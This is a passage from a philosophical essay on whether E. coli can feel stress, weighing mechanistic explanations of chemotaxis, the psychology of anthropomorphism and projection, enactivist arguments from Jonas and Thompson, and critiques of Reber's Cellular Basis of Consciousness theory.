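Many philosophers defend belief in other human minds without relying on analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, the most common view among those who work on the problem is that minds best explain how people behave. This argument is harder to apply to *E. coli* because biologists can already explain some of its behaviour very well without assuming it has a mind.

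The neuroscientist Michael Woodruff makes this objection to Reber's theory in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness* (Woodruff, 2016). He reasons that if sentience is real and has effects, it must do something in a bacterium. Since Reber holds that sentience reduces to biological mechanisms, he argues that it should be visible in the mechanism of chemotaxis. Woodruff goes through the parts, including some thirty genes that build the motor, and finds that they explain the behaviour without sentience. He sees no reason to set aside Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than an explanation needs. He separately questions whether the genes involved show any continuity with those of animals.

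Robinson and colleagues argue more strongly that the few reactions behind a bacterium's choice of direction leave "no place for consciousness or volitional decisions". In their view, the success of ordinary molecular biology means that consciousness isn't needed to explain how cells behave.

Explaining a behavior without mentioning feeling doesn't by itself show that feeling is absent. Neurons are made of molecules, as bacteria are, and the four differential equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to describe the nerve impulse in 1952 contain no term for pain. Neuroscientists may one day trace every step from a burnt finger to a scream, through channels, synapses and muscles, but the person would still be in pain. If a complete mechanism ruled out feeling, a complete neuroscience would show that humans feel nothing, which is absurd.

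A physicist can explain why water boils by describing the motion of its molecules, without using the word "hot". The water is still hot, because its heat consists in that motion. If feeling likewise consists in some physical process, a full description of that process includes the feeling, even if it never uses the word. Robinson and colleagues also say that the mechanisms of consciousness "remain elusive", so it is hard for them to be certain that a particular mechanism doesn't involve consciousness.

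Woodruff's more modest point still holds despite this reply. Humans know of their own feelings without inferring them from behaviour, so they would still have reason to believe in those feelings even with a complete account of the human brain. Nobody has that kind of access to a bacterium. If the reason for attributing feeling to *E. coli* was that nothing else could explain how cleverly it steers, the molecular account removes that reason.

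A mechanistic account of a bacterium's behaviour removes the need to posit feeling only where the account is complete. Chemotaxis is among the best-understood behaviours in biology, but in 2019 Sankha Ghatak and colleagues counted 35% of *E. coli* genes as lacking experimental evidence of what they do. Some of these genes may turn out to have surprising functions. But not knowing what they do isn't evidence of feeling, and biologists who have worked out what a bacterial gene does have so far not needed feeling to explain it.

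A defender can still claim that feeling is part of the known mechanism, perhaps the difference between a receptor's present activity and its resting activity. No measurement of the cell's behaviour would contradict this, because both sides expect the same results. But the claim then needs a theory of feeling that explains why that difference is felt in a bacterium and not elsewhere. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that *E. coli* returns to its resting activity by integral feedback, which engineers also use in cruise control to hold a car at a steady speed on a hill.

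## When the attribution is projection

Someone watching a film of *E. coli* swimming away from acid may find it hard not to think that the cells dislike the acid, even before considering any argument about proteins or common ancestors. *Anthropomorphism* means describing something non-human in terms of human mental states, and it can be right or wrong. A person who says that a dog is afraid of fireworks is anthropomorphising and is probably correct. *Projection* means attributing a state because of how the observer would feel, without independent evidence from the thing observed. A walker who shivers beside a frozen pond and thinks the bacteria in it must be miserable is projecting, because the thought comes only from the walker's own discomfort.

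A projected belief can still be true, and rejecting it merely because of how it arose is the genetic fallacy. But its origin does affect how strongly it counts as evidence. Suppose that 80% of viewers would see distress in the film if the cells felt something, and 80% would also see it if the cells felt nothing. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the viewers' impression shouldn't change anyone's mind. If only 60% would see distress when the cells felt nothing, the ratio would be 1.33, and a starting probability of 1% would rise to about 1.3%.

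Psychologists can't measure these percentages for bacteria, because they would first need to know whether the cells feel anything. But they can find out what gives people the impression that bacteria have feelings, and whether the same causes create that impression about things that have none.

### Moving shapes and the speed of a film

In an experiment published in 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a film of two triangles and a small disc moving around near a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one wrote almost entirely about geometry, and nearly all the others described living beings, usually people. Shapes on a screen feel nothing, so movement alone can give the impression of a mind where there is none. The experiment doesn't show that the students believed what they wrote, since people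 also say that a cartoon character is angry without thinking that the drawing has feelings.

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), Morewedge, Preston and Wegner studied speed of movement. They asked 240 people to each rate some of 22 targets, which were animals, plants and a rock. For each target, participants marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast it moved and another to show how much it appeared to have a mind. On average, humans scored 68 for speed and 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 40 and 32, and rocks 13 and 6.

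The further a target's speed was from human speed, the less mind people attributed to it. The average correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.63 across the three groups of participants. Among targets with brains, a curve that peaked at intermediate speeds accounted for 37% of the variation in mind scores, while a straight line accounted for 6%. Brain weight didn't predict an animal's score.

People already have opinions about wolves and sloths, so in the next experiment 63 students watched nine films of unfamiliar robots, action figures and animated shapes. The medium-speed versions roughly matched the pace of a walking adult, the slow versions ran at 7% to 45% of that speed, and the fast ones ran at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. Students attributed more consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence to the figures when they moved at a human pace. In another experiment, the researchers kept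 a purple blob's movement the same and changed the speed of the animated people behind it. Participants thought the blob had more of a mind when its pace matched theirs.

Changing the speed of a film of a robot doesn't give the robot a mind, so the viewers' impressions depended partly on something unrelated to what the robot was like inside.

Later work raised doubts about what the ratings measured. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, found that people who moved at an average speed attracted more positive judgements in general, and fewer negative ones, than slow or fast people did. They suggest that viewers may like average-speed people more without seeing more mind in them. If so, we can learn less from speed about how people detect minds than the 2007 study claimed. Speed would still be a poor guide to whether something has feelings, because liking it is no better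 evidence of experience than seeing a mind in it.

Neither study included microbes, and the smallest animal in Morewedge and colleagues' study was the housefly. The effect could plausibly extend to films of bacteria, though. *E. coli* swims at roughly 25 micrometres per second, far too small a movement to see with the naked eye. On a screen that magnifies it 2,000 times, the cell crosses five centimetres per second and turns about once a second, like a small animal exploring a room. A different magnification or playback speed would change that apparent pace without changing the cell.

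Someone watching an overheated cell, by contrast, can't see the heat-shock response, in which sigma-32 accumulates and chaperones refold proteins. If they feel sorry for the cell, the sympathy probably comes from knowing that it is hot and remembering how heat feels to a person. This sympathy fits the definition of projection more closely than the reaction to a swimming cell does.

### What makes people see minds

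In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise. The first is knowledge. People know human experience best, so they start from it and correct it if they have a better account of the thing in front of them. The second is the need to predict and control their surroundings, which makes a mind an attractive explanation for anything that behaves erratically. The third is the need for company, which can lead lonely people to treat pets or gadgets as companions.

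The review *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) uses a car to illustrate how the need to predict can lead people to perceive a mind. A car that responds as expected seems mindless, but one that lurches forward during braking may seem to have a mind of its own. The review reports that people rely more on mental explanations when they are busy with another task and can't work out a fuller causal explanation. Under those conditions, adults are more likely to accept that the sun shines in order to nurture life.

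According to Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015), people also project human mental states onto animals more readily the more closely the animals resemble humans in form and behaviour. *E. coli* has no face or limbs, so on this measure people should be reluctant to see a mind in it. The word "stress" may offset some of this reluctance by bringing human experience to mind. The cell's irregular tumbling could also look like indecision to a viewer who doesn't know about CheY.

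The theory explains both correct and mistaken attributions, so it can't by itself distinguish them. People see minds in other people partly because other people look and act like them, and that resemblance reflects similar brains inherited from common ancestors. But an observer's loneliness or mental workload has no connection with what is happening inside a bacterium, so an intuition that grows stronger when the observer is tired or alone deserves less trust than one that grows stronger as the observer learns more about the organism.

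### Jennings and the large amoeba

The American zoologist Herbert Jennings had studied single-celled organisms for years when he wrote *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). He wrote that if an amoeba were a large animal that people met in everyday life, they would immediately attribute pleasure, pain, hunger and desire to it, on exactly the same basis as they do to a dog. Investigators train themselves to suppress this impression, but he found that it tended to return more strongly after thorough study.

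Jennings also thought that attributing such states would be useful. Treating a dog as conscious lets people predict and control what it does, whereas they gain nothing by treating a stone that way. If an amoeba were as large as a whale, assuming it was hungry might save a person from being eaten. Even with an amoeba of ordinary size, Jennings thought the habit helped researchers at the microscope anticipate its next move.

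When attributing a mental state to an organism helps us predict its behavior, that supports a claim about function more than one about feeling. A swimmer trying to avoid a giant amoeba needs to know that it will pursue and engulf food, but doesn't need to know whether its hunger is unpleasant. Similarly, people predict a chess program's moves by asking what it is trying to protect, whether or not the program has experiences.

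Jennings distinguished function from feeling. He held that organisms from amoebae and bacteria to humans react negatively to powerful and injurious agents, and that this behaviour naturally suggests a similar physiological state in all of them. He described this state as interference with the processes that sustain the organism, and its opposite as relief from that interference. This is close to Levin's functional definition of stress. But Jennings added that we know nothing about what feelings, if any, accompany such a state in animals other than ourselves.

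He wrote in his preface that nobody can verify claims that animals are or aren't conscious. At the end of the book, he wrote that "no increase of objective knowledge can ever solve" the problem of consciousness outside oneself. He thought the objective evidence supported widespread consciousness among animals as strongly as such evidence could, but was still compatible with any belief on the matter.

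Jennings's thought experiment weakens both the intuition that an amoeba has feelings and the intuition that it doesn't. Size has no obvious connection with feeling, so denying an amoeba feelings only because it is tiny is as poorly founded as the sympathy people would have for a large one. Jennings probably overstated the difficulty of verifying feelings, however. No one can check a dog's pain directly, but if painkillers restore a lame dog's normal walk, it is more likely that the dog was in pain. Indirect evidence counts if it would be less likely in the absence of the feeling.

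His example also fits amoebae better than *E. coli*. An amoeba pursues and surrounds its prey, sometimes for minutes. *E. coli* absorbs dissolved food and steers by changing how often it tumbles, so a version the size of a dog would look more like a motor that keeps switching direction than a hunting animal.

### The opposite error

Frans de Waal, the primatologist whom Sober credits with the parsimony argument about shared behaviour, introduced the term "anthropodenial" in the 1990s for the refusal to recognise human-like traits in animals, or animal-like traits in humans. At the time, many scientists treated anthropomorphism as the only mistake worth guarding against. Young chimpanzees, for example, make hoarse, breathy noises when tickled. A cautious observer might call these "vocalised panting" when "laughter" would describe them better. Because chimpanzees are such close relatives of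 humans, de Waal's parsimony argument favours "laughter".

People have mistakenly doubted pain even in other humans. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial with premature babies who needed surgery on a blood vessel near the heart. Babies who received the painkiller fentanyl had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications afterwards than those who didn't. A hormonal response doesn't guarantee felt stress, but it added to other strong evidence: the babies had human brains and nerves, and they cried and pulled away when hurt.

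De Waal applied his argument mainly to apes and other mammals, and it is already much weaker for organisms far more closely related to us than bacteria are. *E. coli* is a very distant relative, and its avoidance behaviour isn't homologous to ours. These facts are evidence about the organism, so someone who cites them to deny that *E. coli* feels stress isn't guilty of anthropodenial, though someone who denies it just because the idea sounds silly might be.

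### Controlled anthropomorphism

CBC's supporters think people should trust their impressions more than scientists usually allow. *All living organisms are sentient* (Reber, Baluska and Miller, 2022) argues that every organism, including the simplest bacterium, has experiences that feel good or bad. It gives the example of a fish flopping about in the bottom of a boat, which we recognise at once as suffering although we have no idea what a fish's distress is like. The paper concludes that "some controlled anthropomorphism" can be very useful even without access to the animal's point of view.

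They are right that recognising a state doesn't require knowing exactly what it is like. A man can know that a woman in labour is in pain without any idea how labour feels. But the word "controlled" matters a great deal, because immediate recognition can be wrong. Salt sprinkled on freshly skinned frog's legs makes the muscles twitch, and diners who see the legs kick on a plate often recoil, even though the frog is dead and can't suffer, whatever may be happening in the muscle cells.

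With fish, other evidence can serve as the control. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acid into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side and rubbed their lips on the gravel, and Sneddon found that morphine reduced these reactions. Fish also have nerve endings that respond to injury and a brain that receives their signals. An observer who began by projecting could therefore find independent evidence for the attribution, which would then no longer depend on how the flopping looked.

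The ethologist Gordon Burghardt recommended a similar procedure in the 1980s, which he called "critical anthropomorphism". A researcher may use human experience to form a hypothesis about an animal, but then has to derive predictions and test them. This works only if the hypothesis rules out some results. A researcher who imagines being a starving *E. coli* cell might expect hunger to make the cell search harder for food or lie still to save energy. A starving cell makes fewer flagella as RpoS builds up, which seems to fit the second guess, but more flagella would have fitted the first, so neither result tests the idea that the cell feels hunger.

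Reber and his colleagues also appeal to learning, memory and communication in bacteria. These are observations about the organism, so CBC isn't based on projection alone. Whether they are evidence of sentience depends on a theory connecting the two, which the flopping fish example doesn't provide.

### Jonas and knowledge from within

The philosopher Hans Jonas offered a more fundamental defence of starting from human experience. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that people can understand living things only because they are alive themselves. *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (Bogotá, 2024) sets out the reasoning.

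Jonas began with metabolism, the continual exchange of matter between an organism and its surroundings. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same material, a bacterium remains the same bacterium while its material changes, so its identity must lie in its form, which it maintains itself. The organism therefore has a certain independence from any particular piece of matter, but it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas called this combination of independence and need "needful freedom". He inferred that an organism is concerned with its own continuation, and that this concern directs it outward, towards what it needs, and gives it some kind of inwardness.

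Jonas imagined a god who was a perfect mathematician but had no body. This god could follow every chemical reaction in a bacterium and still miss that the reactions serve to keep an organism alive. Jonas thought humans can see this because they have bodies that need things, and so "happen to have inside knowledge".

Jonas's work later influenced *enactivism*, an approach in cognitive science that treats the mind as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. One of its founders, the biologist Francisco Varela, had developed the idea of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, with Humberto Maturana. A cell is autopoietic because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, and the membrane keeps the reactions going. In 1997 Varela described bacteria swimming in a gradient of sucrose. A scientist can analyse this in terms of membranes, fluid and beating flagella.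 But he argued that the sucrose counts as food only because of the perspective of the bacterium as a whole, and that without the bacterium the chemistry would have no special significance.

*E. coli* shows that Varela was right about food. The W strain can live on sucrose, while the common laboratory strain K-12 can't, so whether sucrose is food depends on the cell as well as the sugar. But this kind of dependence is also common among things that feel nothing. Petrol fuels one engine and ruins another without either engine having to experience anything.

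Unlike an engine, an organism also produces and repairs itself. Later enactivists, especially Ezequiel Di Paolo, added *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to regulate itself according to whether conditions are moving it closer to or further from death. They call the resulting behaviour *sense-making*. A bacterium does this when it swims towards glucose and away from the poison phenol, treating glucose as good for it and phenol as bad.

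Bogotá distinguishes two ways of describing sense-making. The operational description covers only how the cell is organised and what it does. The phenomenological description, which takes its terms from the study of experience, also attributes concern and a perspective from within to the cell. Varela and Andreas Weber drew on Jonas to add this second description in 2002, and Evan Thompson developed it in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*.

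The operational description is close to functional valence, but even at this level the behaviour only loosely matches what is good for the cell. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, because they fit its receptors. The immediate cause of the swimming is therefore the state of the receptors, not the value of the chemical to the cell. This doesn't rule out feeling, since people enjoy saccharin although it doesn't nourish them.

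### Whether Jonas was projecting

In 2016 the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected that Jonas attributed purposes and concerns familiar from human life to all organisms. They considered this anthropomorphism unacceptable in a science of the mind, and recommended returning to Maturana's version of autopoiesis, which doesn't need it. Paulo De Jesus made a similar criticism that year. In *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, Kee (2018) summarises De Jesus as accusing enactivists of confusing how we know about organisms with what organisms are. De Jesus also thought that enactivists could reach other minds only by analogy, inference or projection.

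The critics disagreed on some points. In *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, De Jesus replied that Villalobos and Ward used "anthropomorphism" ambiguously, that their own proposal was open to the same accusation, and that they needed to explain why anthropomorphism conflicts with science. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* defended a "modern" form that it considered compatible with the life sciences. These replies are partly persuasive, since science has no general rule against describing an animal in human terms, and primatologists do it with good results. But allowing such descriptions doesn't show that any particular one is true.

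*Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* answered the critics differently, arguing that enactivists do try to give a rigorous scientific justification for attributing purposes to organisms. Biologists can investigate self-production and adaptivity without consulting their own feelings. This is a good defence of the operational description, but it gives no further support for attributing an inner perspective to the organism.

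Sigurd Hverven and Thomas Netland argued in 2021 that critics had misread Jonas as starting with a private experience and projecting it outwards. They read him as saying that people first discover inwardness in encounters with other living bodies, and come to understand their own inner life partly through those encounters. A baby responds to its mother's face long before it can reflect on its own mind. If this is correct, the traditional argument from analogy gets the order wrong, because people don't infer other minds from prior knowledge of their own.

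Humans may well come to recognise minds by perceiving them directly, but it doesn't follow that every such perception is accurate. Heider and Simmel's students watched a film of moving triangles and immediately saw living beings, without any apparent inference. People encounter bacteria mainly through microscopes and films, where magnification and playback speed affect what they see. An encounter can suggest that *E. coli* has an inner life, but we need other evidence to judge whether it does, because triangles can give the same impression.

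Some of Jonas's defenders read him as claiming that we can understand metabolism, in which an organism remains itself while its matter constantly changes, only by thinking of the organism as a self with needs. Bogotá, drawing partly on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, defends the related view that a biologist can recognise something as an organism only through a kind of empathy, and that organisms must be subjects in the broadest sense.

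If biologists really can't pick out a bacterium as a living unit without thinking of it as a self, that would be a fact about biologists, and it could be true even if the bacterium felt nothing. The argument would better support the claim that the bacterium feels something if the empathy involved had to be accurate, but whether it does is the point in dispute. And "a subject in the broadest sense" might mean only an individual that acts on its own behalf, which *E. coli* certainly is.

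Enactivists often accept this narrower meaning. Kee quotes Giovanna Colombetti, who explains that living systems have a point of view from which the world acquires meaning for them, but that this doesn't imply that all forms of life are conscious, even minimally. Kee thinks the language of experience therefore causes confusion. He recommends keeping it for sentient creatures and studying the continuity between life and mind from the top down, beginning with the animals closest to us. Under this rule, an enactivist could say that *E. coli* regulates itself in response to danger but would need a separate reason to call it distressed.

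None of the replies to the charge of projection establishes that *E. coli* feels stress. Several give good reasons to think that it has needs and that some conditions are bad for it. A temperature of 57 °C is certainly bad for it, but the bacterium would feel stress only if being at that temperature were also unpleasant for it.

### Thompson's change of mind

Although Thompson relied on Jonas in *Mind in Life*, he tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems, which excluded bacteria. In a later paper, *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he concluded that his reasons for this restriction had been weak.

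In 2007 he suggested that to feel something, an organism must be able to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognising it as one's own. He had also worried that attributing consciousness to cells would make it hard to relate consciousness to the body's unconscious processes. He now says this worry failed to distinguish a free-living cell from a cell inside a larger animal.

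His remaining reason was that consciousness involves some self-awareness, which seemed to need a nervous system. In 2022 he objected that a swimming bacterium might sense its own movement and so be minimally aware of itself. Research on chemotaxis gives this little support. In Macnab and Koshland's mixing experiment, the experimenters changed the concentration, but the cells reacted as if they had swum up a gradient. At least in this system, the cell responds to a change in concentration without registering whether its own swimming caused it.

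Giving up arguments against bacterial feeling doesn't amount to having arguments for it, and Thompson is careful about this. He sets out how an enactivist might try to prove that all life is sentient. In shortened form, the argument runs:

1. Anything that produces itself and regulates itself to stay alive is sense-making, because it responds to conditions as good or bad for it.
2. Every living cell does this.
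3. Sense-making requires motivation and feelings of attraction or repulsion.
4. So every living cell has feelings.

Thompson identifies the third step as the problem. Responding to what is good or bad for oneself doesn't logically imply finding it pleasant or unpleasant. And as long as biologists can explain the behaviour without feeling, adding feeling doesn't explain it better. He makes the same objection to Jonas, to Weber and Varela, and to CBC. Sense-making also seems to occur in systems that few people would consider sentient individuals, such as immune systems and insect colonies, which may both maintain themselves in the required way.

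Like Jonas, Thompson thinks that people recognise life by relying on their own experience of being alive, which includes feeling that things are good or bad. He allows that someone who accepts this as a condition of understanding life at all might extend feeling to every organism. But he says that such an argument lies outside ordinary science and doesn't answer scientific questions, including whether a bacterium's sensing feels good or bad to it. Since felt stress requires such a feeling, the argument doesn't settle whether E. coli feels stress.

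Thompson also doubts the view that only animals feel. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who have proposed an account of how consciousness evolved, point out that humans and other animals can evaluate stimuli and coordinate movements unconsciously. Thompson replies that people who adjust their posture without noticing do so as conscious beings, so such cases don't show that the same abilities are unconscious in a bacterium. His objection is reasonable for posture but weaker for human cells that make HSP70 in a laboratory dish, where no conscious person is present, though the cells themselves may feel something.

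Ginsburg and Jablonka also say that anyone who assumes that stress responses involve feelings has adopted an axiom rather than given an argument. Thompson thinks an axiom can gain support by leading to new models and experiments that improve our understanding of life and sentience. By that standard, the assumption that *E. coli* has feelings has little support so far. Researchers worked out heat shock, the SOS response and chemotaxis without it. Its supporters would need to name an experiment whose result they can predict better by assuming that *E. coli* has feelings than by assuming that it doesn't.

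Thompson also describes a problem of circular reasoning, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Researchers need a well-tested theory of consciousness to find out which organisms are sentient, but to test a theory, they have to assume something about which organisms are sentient. People who start with different assumptions can therefore each find their own theory confirmed.

At one point in the paper, the disagreement rests on how bacteria look to different people. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks sentience comes in degrees, and he was long unsure whether it might extend to bacteria. After considering how bacteria behave and what produces that behaviour, he decided against it, writing that feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson readily sees feeling in bacteria. He recalls how the biologist Lynn Margulis showed him her films of bacteria and other microbes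 while arguing that they were sentient, and says that his perception of life completely changed.

Both men understand the biology and report their impressions honestly. But Margulis's films could have had this effect on Thompson whether or not the bacteria in them felt anything, and Godfrey-Smith's sense that something is missing could equally come from how little bacteria resemble the animals he studies. Thompson concludes that neither the case for feeling in all living things nor the case for feeling only in animals is conclusive.

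## Theories on which every cell feels

Thompson leaves open whether bacteria feel anything. The psychologist Arthur Reber thinks they do, and has been developing his theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), since the 1990s. If CBC is right, being a living cell is enough for *E. coli* to have experiences, so the five-step argument from human stress is unnecessary.

### How CBC grew

Reber's theory began with a green caterpillar eating his basil. In *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind*, Reber (2016) recalls that it seemed to choose where to bite next and clipped each leaf a little differently, and that he kept feeling it was conscious. He then proposed, as an axiom, that any organism with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to its surroundings and the ability to move about has the biological foundations of mind. The axiom excludes plants and fungi, which have rigid cell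 walls and stay put. Reber also excludes computers, because he thinks experience depends on living material. In his view, even a poker program that can beat many people doesn't know anything about poker.

*E. coli* doesn't fit this axiom neatly. Its wall is slightly flexible but stiff enough to hold the cell in a rod shape. Most strains can swim, but *Shigella*, a dysentery-causing group that geneticists count as *E. coli* strains, can't. Taken literally, the axiom implies that a laboratory *E. coli* has a mind but a very close relative that has lost its flagella doesn't.

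Reber has since dropped these conditions. The philosopher Paco Calvo asked why he had left out plants, and Reber (2018), in *Sentient plants?*, conceded that Calvo had some good points but raised difficulties such as the energy a plant would need to be sentient. A year later, Reber (2019), in *A bull-session with bacteria*, publicised his theory with an imaginary interview of two bacteria. By the end of 2023, Reber, Miller and colleagues, in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, were claiming that life and sentience are "coterminous", meaning that all living things, including plants, are conscious and nothing else is.

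In *The Sentient Cell*, published the same year, Reber, Baluska and Miller credited cells with a richer mental life. Robinson and colleagues quote a passage from the book that lists self-awareness among the components of consciousness, along with learning, memory and experiences that feel good or bad. They object that CBC originally attributed to cells only the most basic form of consciousness, and that the larger claim is even harder to test.

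| | CBC in 2016 | CBC in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisms feel | Those that sense, move about and have flexible cell walls | Every living thing |
| What the simplest ones have | Primitive subjective reactions, including pain | Self-awareness and decision-making as well |
| How evolution works | By the classical principles of evolutionary biology | Largely through the choices of intelligent cells |

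Both versions imply that *E. coli* can feel something like stress. Reber wrote in 2016, "Every organism feels pain." He described pain as what an organism experiences when it touches something that damages or could damage its tissue, and he took withdrawal as a sign that the experience is negative. A cell that swims away from acid does withdraw, but Thompson points out that responsiveness is different from sentience unless it includes a response to something felt as good or bad. Reber's description of pain assumes that the organism feels something, so he needs separate arguments to show that a bacterium experiences anything.

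### Continuity between bacteria and people

Reber starts from the way evolution builds new abilities on old ones, which he pictures as a pyramid with the oldest and most stable features at its base. Neuroscientists already reason like this, he says. Eric Kandel studied memory in the sea slug *Aplysia*, and others have studied vision in starfish and horseshoe crabs, because these simple forms of memory and vision share a core with ours. Reber sees no reason to treat consciousness differently, so if people have pains and pleasures, simpler organisms should have precursors of them.

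*Aplysia* has about 20,000 neurons, though, and starfish and horseshoe crabs have nervous systems too. Reber's examples show continuity among animals with neurons, but they don't support the much longer step to bacteria. Also, a "precursor" of pain could be either a simple form of pain or a reaction without any feeling that later evolved into pain. Early feathers were a precursor of flight in the second sense, since they probably kept some dinosaurs warm long before any of their descendants flew.

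Broude (2016), in *Still wondering how flesh can feel*, similarly argues that Reber needs to defend continuity of mind, not just assert it. She adds that playing down the differences between species makes it easier to believe that the earliest ones were sentient. Brian Key (2016), who had argued earlier that year that fish don't feel pain, is harsher in *Cellular basis of consciousness*. He accuses Reber of relying on supposition and misunderstanding evolutionary theory, and finds little in CBC that explains or predicts anything about experience.

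Reber had already answered Key's argument about fish. He wrote that perhaps nobody can know what a fish experiences, but by that standard nobody could know whether Kandel's slugs really had memories. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Researchers can establish that a slug remembers by showing that past events change its behaviour, because memory in that sense is a function. Pain is partly a matter of how something feels, so behavioural tests leave it partly open whether a fish is in pain.

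Michael Woodruff argues that if sentience is as old as Reber believes, shared genes should link bacterial sensing to animal sensing. He compares this to the Hox genes, which control the development of body segments in animals as different as flies and humans. He finds no such link in the genes for chemotaxis. Later genome surveys support him on this point, since animals appear to lack the whole family of phosphate-passing protein pairs to which CheA and CheY belong.

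Beyond chemotaxis, there is more genetic continuity between bacteria and nervous systems than Woodruff allows. *E. coli* has a potassium channel, Kch, from the same large family as potassium channels in human neurons. The bacterium *Gloeobacter* has a channel related to the receptors for acetylcholine and GABA, two of the brain's chemical messengers. Like homologous chaperones, these channels don't show that bacteria feel, because a channel can work in heart muscle or a kidney without anyone feeling it.

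Reber has a different reply. Discussing fish, he wrote that "the particular physiological mechanism in use is not an issue" because there are several ways to experience pain. If so, missing genes don't count against his theory. But he then loses much of the support he wanted from common descent. Shared ancestry is a reason to expect shared mechanisms, and it is a reason to expect shared feeling only if the feeling depends on those mechanisms.

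Reber's later views weaken the continuity argument further. In his first reply to his critics, he said that CBC was grounded in classical principles of evolutionary biology. By 2023, he and his colleagues wrote that the problems with the standard theory of evolution are "likely fatal", and that cells steer their own evolution by choosing how to use their genes. Robinson and colleagues answer that the standard theory is still dominant. They add that nobody knows whether such changes in gene use last long enough in nature to matter, and that there is no evidence that cells make them consciously.

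### When feeling first appeared

Anyone who thinks feeling began with brains has to explain how a brain first produced it. Reber calls this the Emergentist's Dilemma and thinks most researchers have ignored it. He mentions a science-fiction story in which the world's telephone network grows so complex that it becomes conscious. Serious theories attribute consciousness to particular brain circuits instead, but Reber argues that they still need a miracle when the right circuit suddenly produces consciousness.

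Reber prefers to treat feeling as physicists treat gravity. In his view, the right kind of living matter has subjective experience just as anything with mass has gravity. He thinks this removes the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem", the question of why any physical process comes with experience. He admits that CBC also requires a miracle, though "a very small one".

The philosopher Derek Ball (2016) doubts that the problem has gone away. He argues that to solve it, Reber would have to explain how having a flexible cell wall, sensitivity and locomotion could be the same thing as having a felt inner life. Philosophers have proposed general reasons why such identities seem puzzling even when they are true, and Reber could borrow one. But any physicalist could use it equally well, including one who identifies feeling with brain activity. In a commentary titled *Consciousness and evolutionary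 biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also denies that going back to primitive organisms makes the miracle smaller.

The comparison with gravity also leaves out the evidence for gravity. Physicists don't have to accept as an axiom that small objects attract each other, because Henry Cavendish measured the pull between lead balls in 1798. Nobody has made a comparable measurement of experience in a cell.

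Max Velmans, a psychologist, noticed that the 2016 version contained its own jump, from rigid cells that feel nothing to flexible, mobile ones that feel something. Extending CBC to all life removes that jump but leaves the one between chemistry and the first cell. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this as their "own emergentist's dilemma". They suspect that the cell's internal skeleton, its membrane and receptors, and the movement of molecules through the membrane together allow it to detect, evaluate and mentally represent events. Biologists can study these structures, but the proposal doesn't explain why the result would be felt. Velmans suggests that a theory without any jump would have to treat consciousness as basic to the universe, like matter and energy. That view is incompatible with CBC, which limits consciousness to living things.

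Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg defend emergence directly. They argue that living things have many properties that their parts lack, and that consciousness could be another. *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (Feinberg and Mallatt, 2020) describes three levels: life, nervous systems and certain special features of complex brains. If these features accumulated over millions of years, feeling could have appeared gradually, as flight did among animals that first jumped and then glided. No defender of emergence thinks that the ancestors of birds were "dumb as rocks", the premise on which Reber and colleagues ask how birds could have become sentient.

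One advantage of CBC is that it needs feeling to have arisen only once, whereas Mallatt and Feinberg think it arose separately in early vertebrates and early arthropods. Other things being equal, Sober's rule of fewest evolutionary changes favours a single origin. The advantage is small, since complex features often evolve more than once, as camera-like eyes did in vertebrates and squid.

An early origin also makes the survival of feeling hard to explain, because evolution tends to remove what organisms don't use. Fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes, and bacteria that live inside insects lose hundreds of genes. For feeling to have lasted more than three billion years in bacteria, it must either have stayed useful or come automatically with being alive. If it stayed useful, it must do something in the cell, and nobody has found anything it does in the well-studied pathways. Reber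 could say instead that it comes automatically with being alive, but then feeling was never an adaptation that selection preserved, and his pyramid of useful old features gives no reason to expect it.

Neither side can yet explain why any physical system feels anything. Brain-based theories have an advantage because researchers can alter a person's brain and ask them what changed.

### Behaviour that looks intelligent

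Reber relies increasingly on what bacteria can do. In 2023 he and his colleagues listed associative learning, stable memory, navigation, decisions, anticipation, cooperation and a primitive altruism. They found it "simply inconceivable" that a cluster of "dumb" mechanisms could produce all this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skilled behaviour by something that doesn't understand what it is doing. Reber and colleagues reply that, without comprehension, each competence would have had to evolve separately, which they consider improbable.

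But separate evolution of this kind is common. Heat shock, DNA repair and chemotaxis in *E. coli* use largely different genes. New abilities also seldom have to evolve from nothing. Many of the bacterium's thirty or so sensor pairs arose when a mutation duplicated an existing pair and later mutations altered the copy.

Altruism doesn't need comprehension either. Some *E. coli* strains carry genes for colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria. When damaged DNA sets off the SOS response, a few cells make colicin, burst and release it. Neighbours with the same genes are immune and gain when their competitors die. Whether or not the bursting cell feels anything, natural selection can favour the bursting because surviving relatives carry copies of the genes for it.

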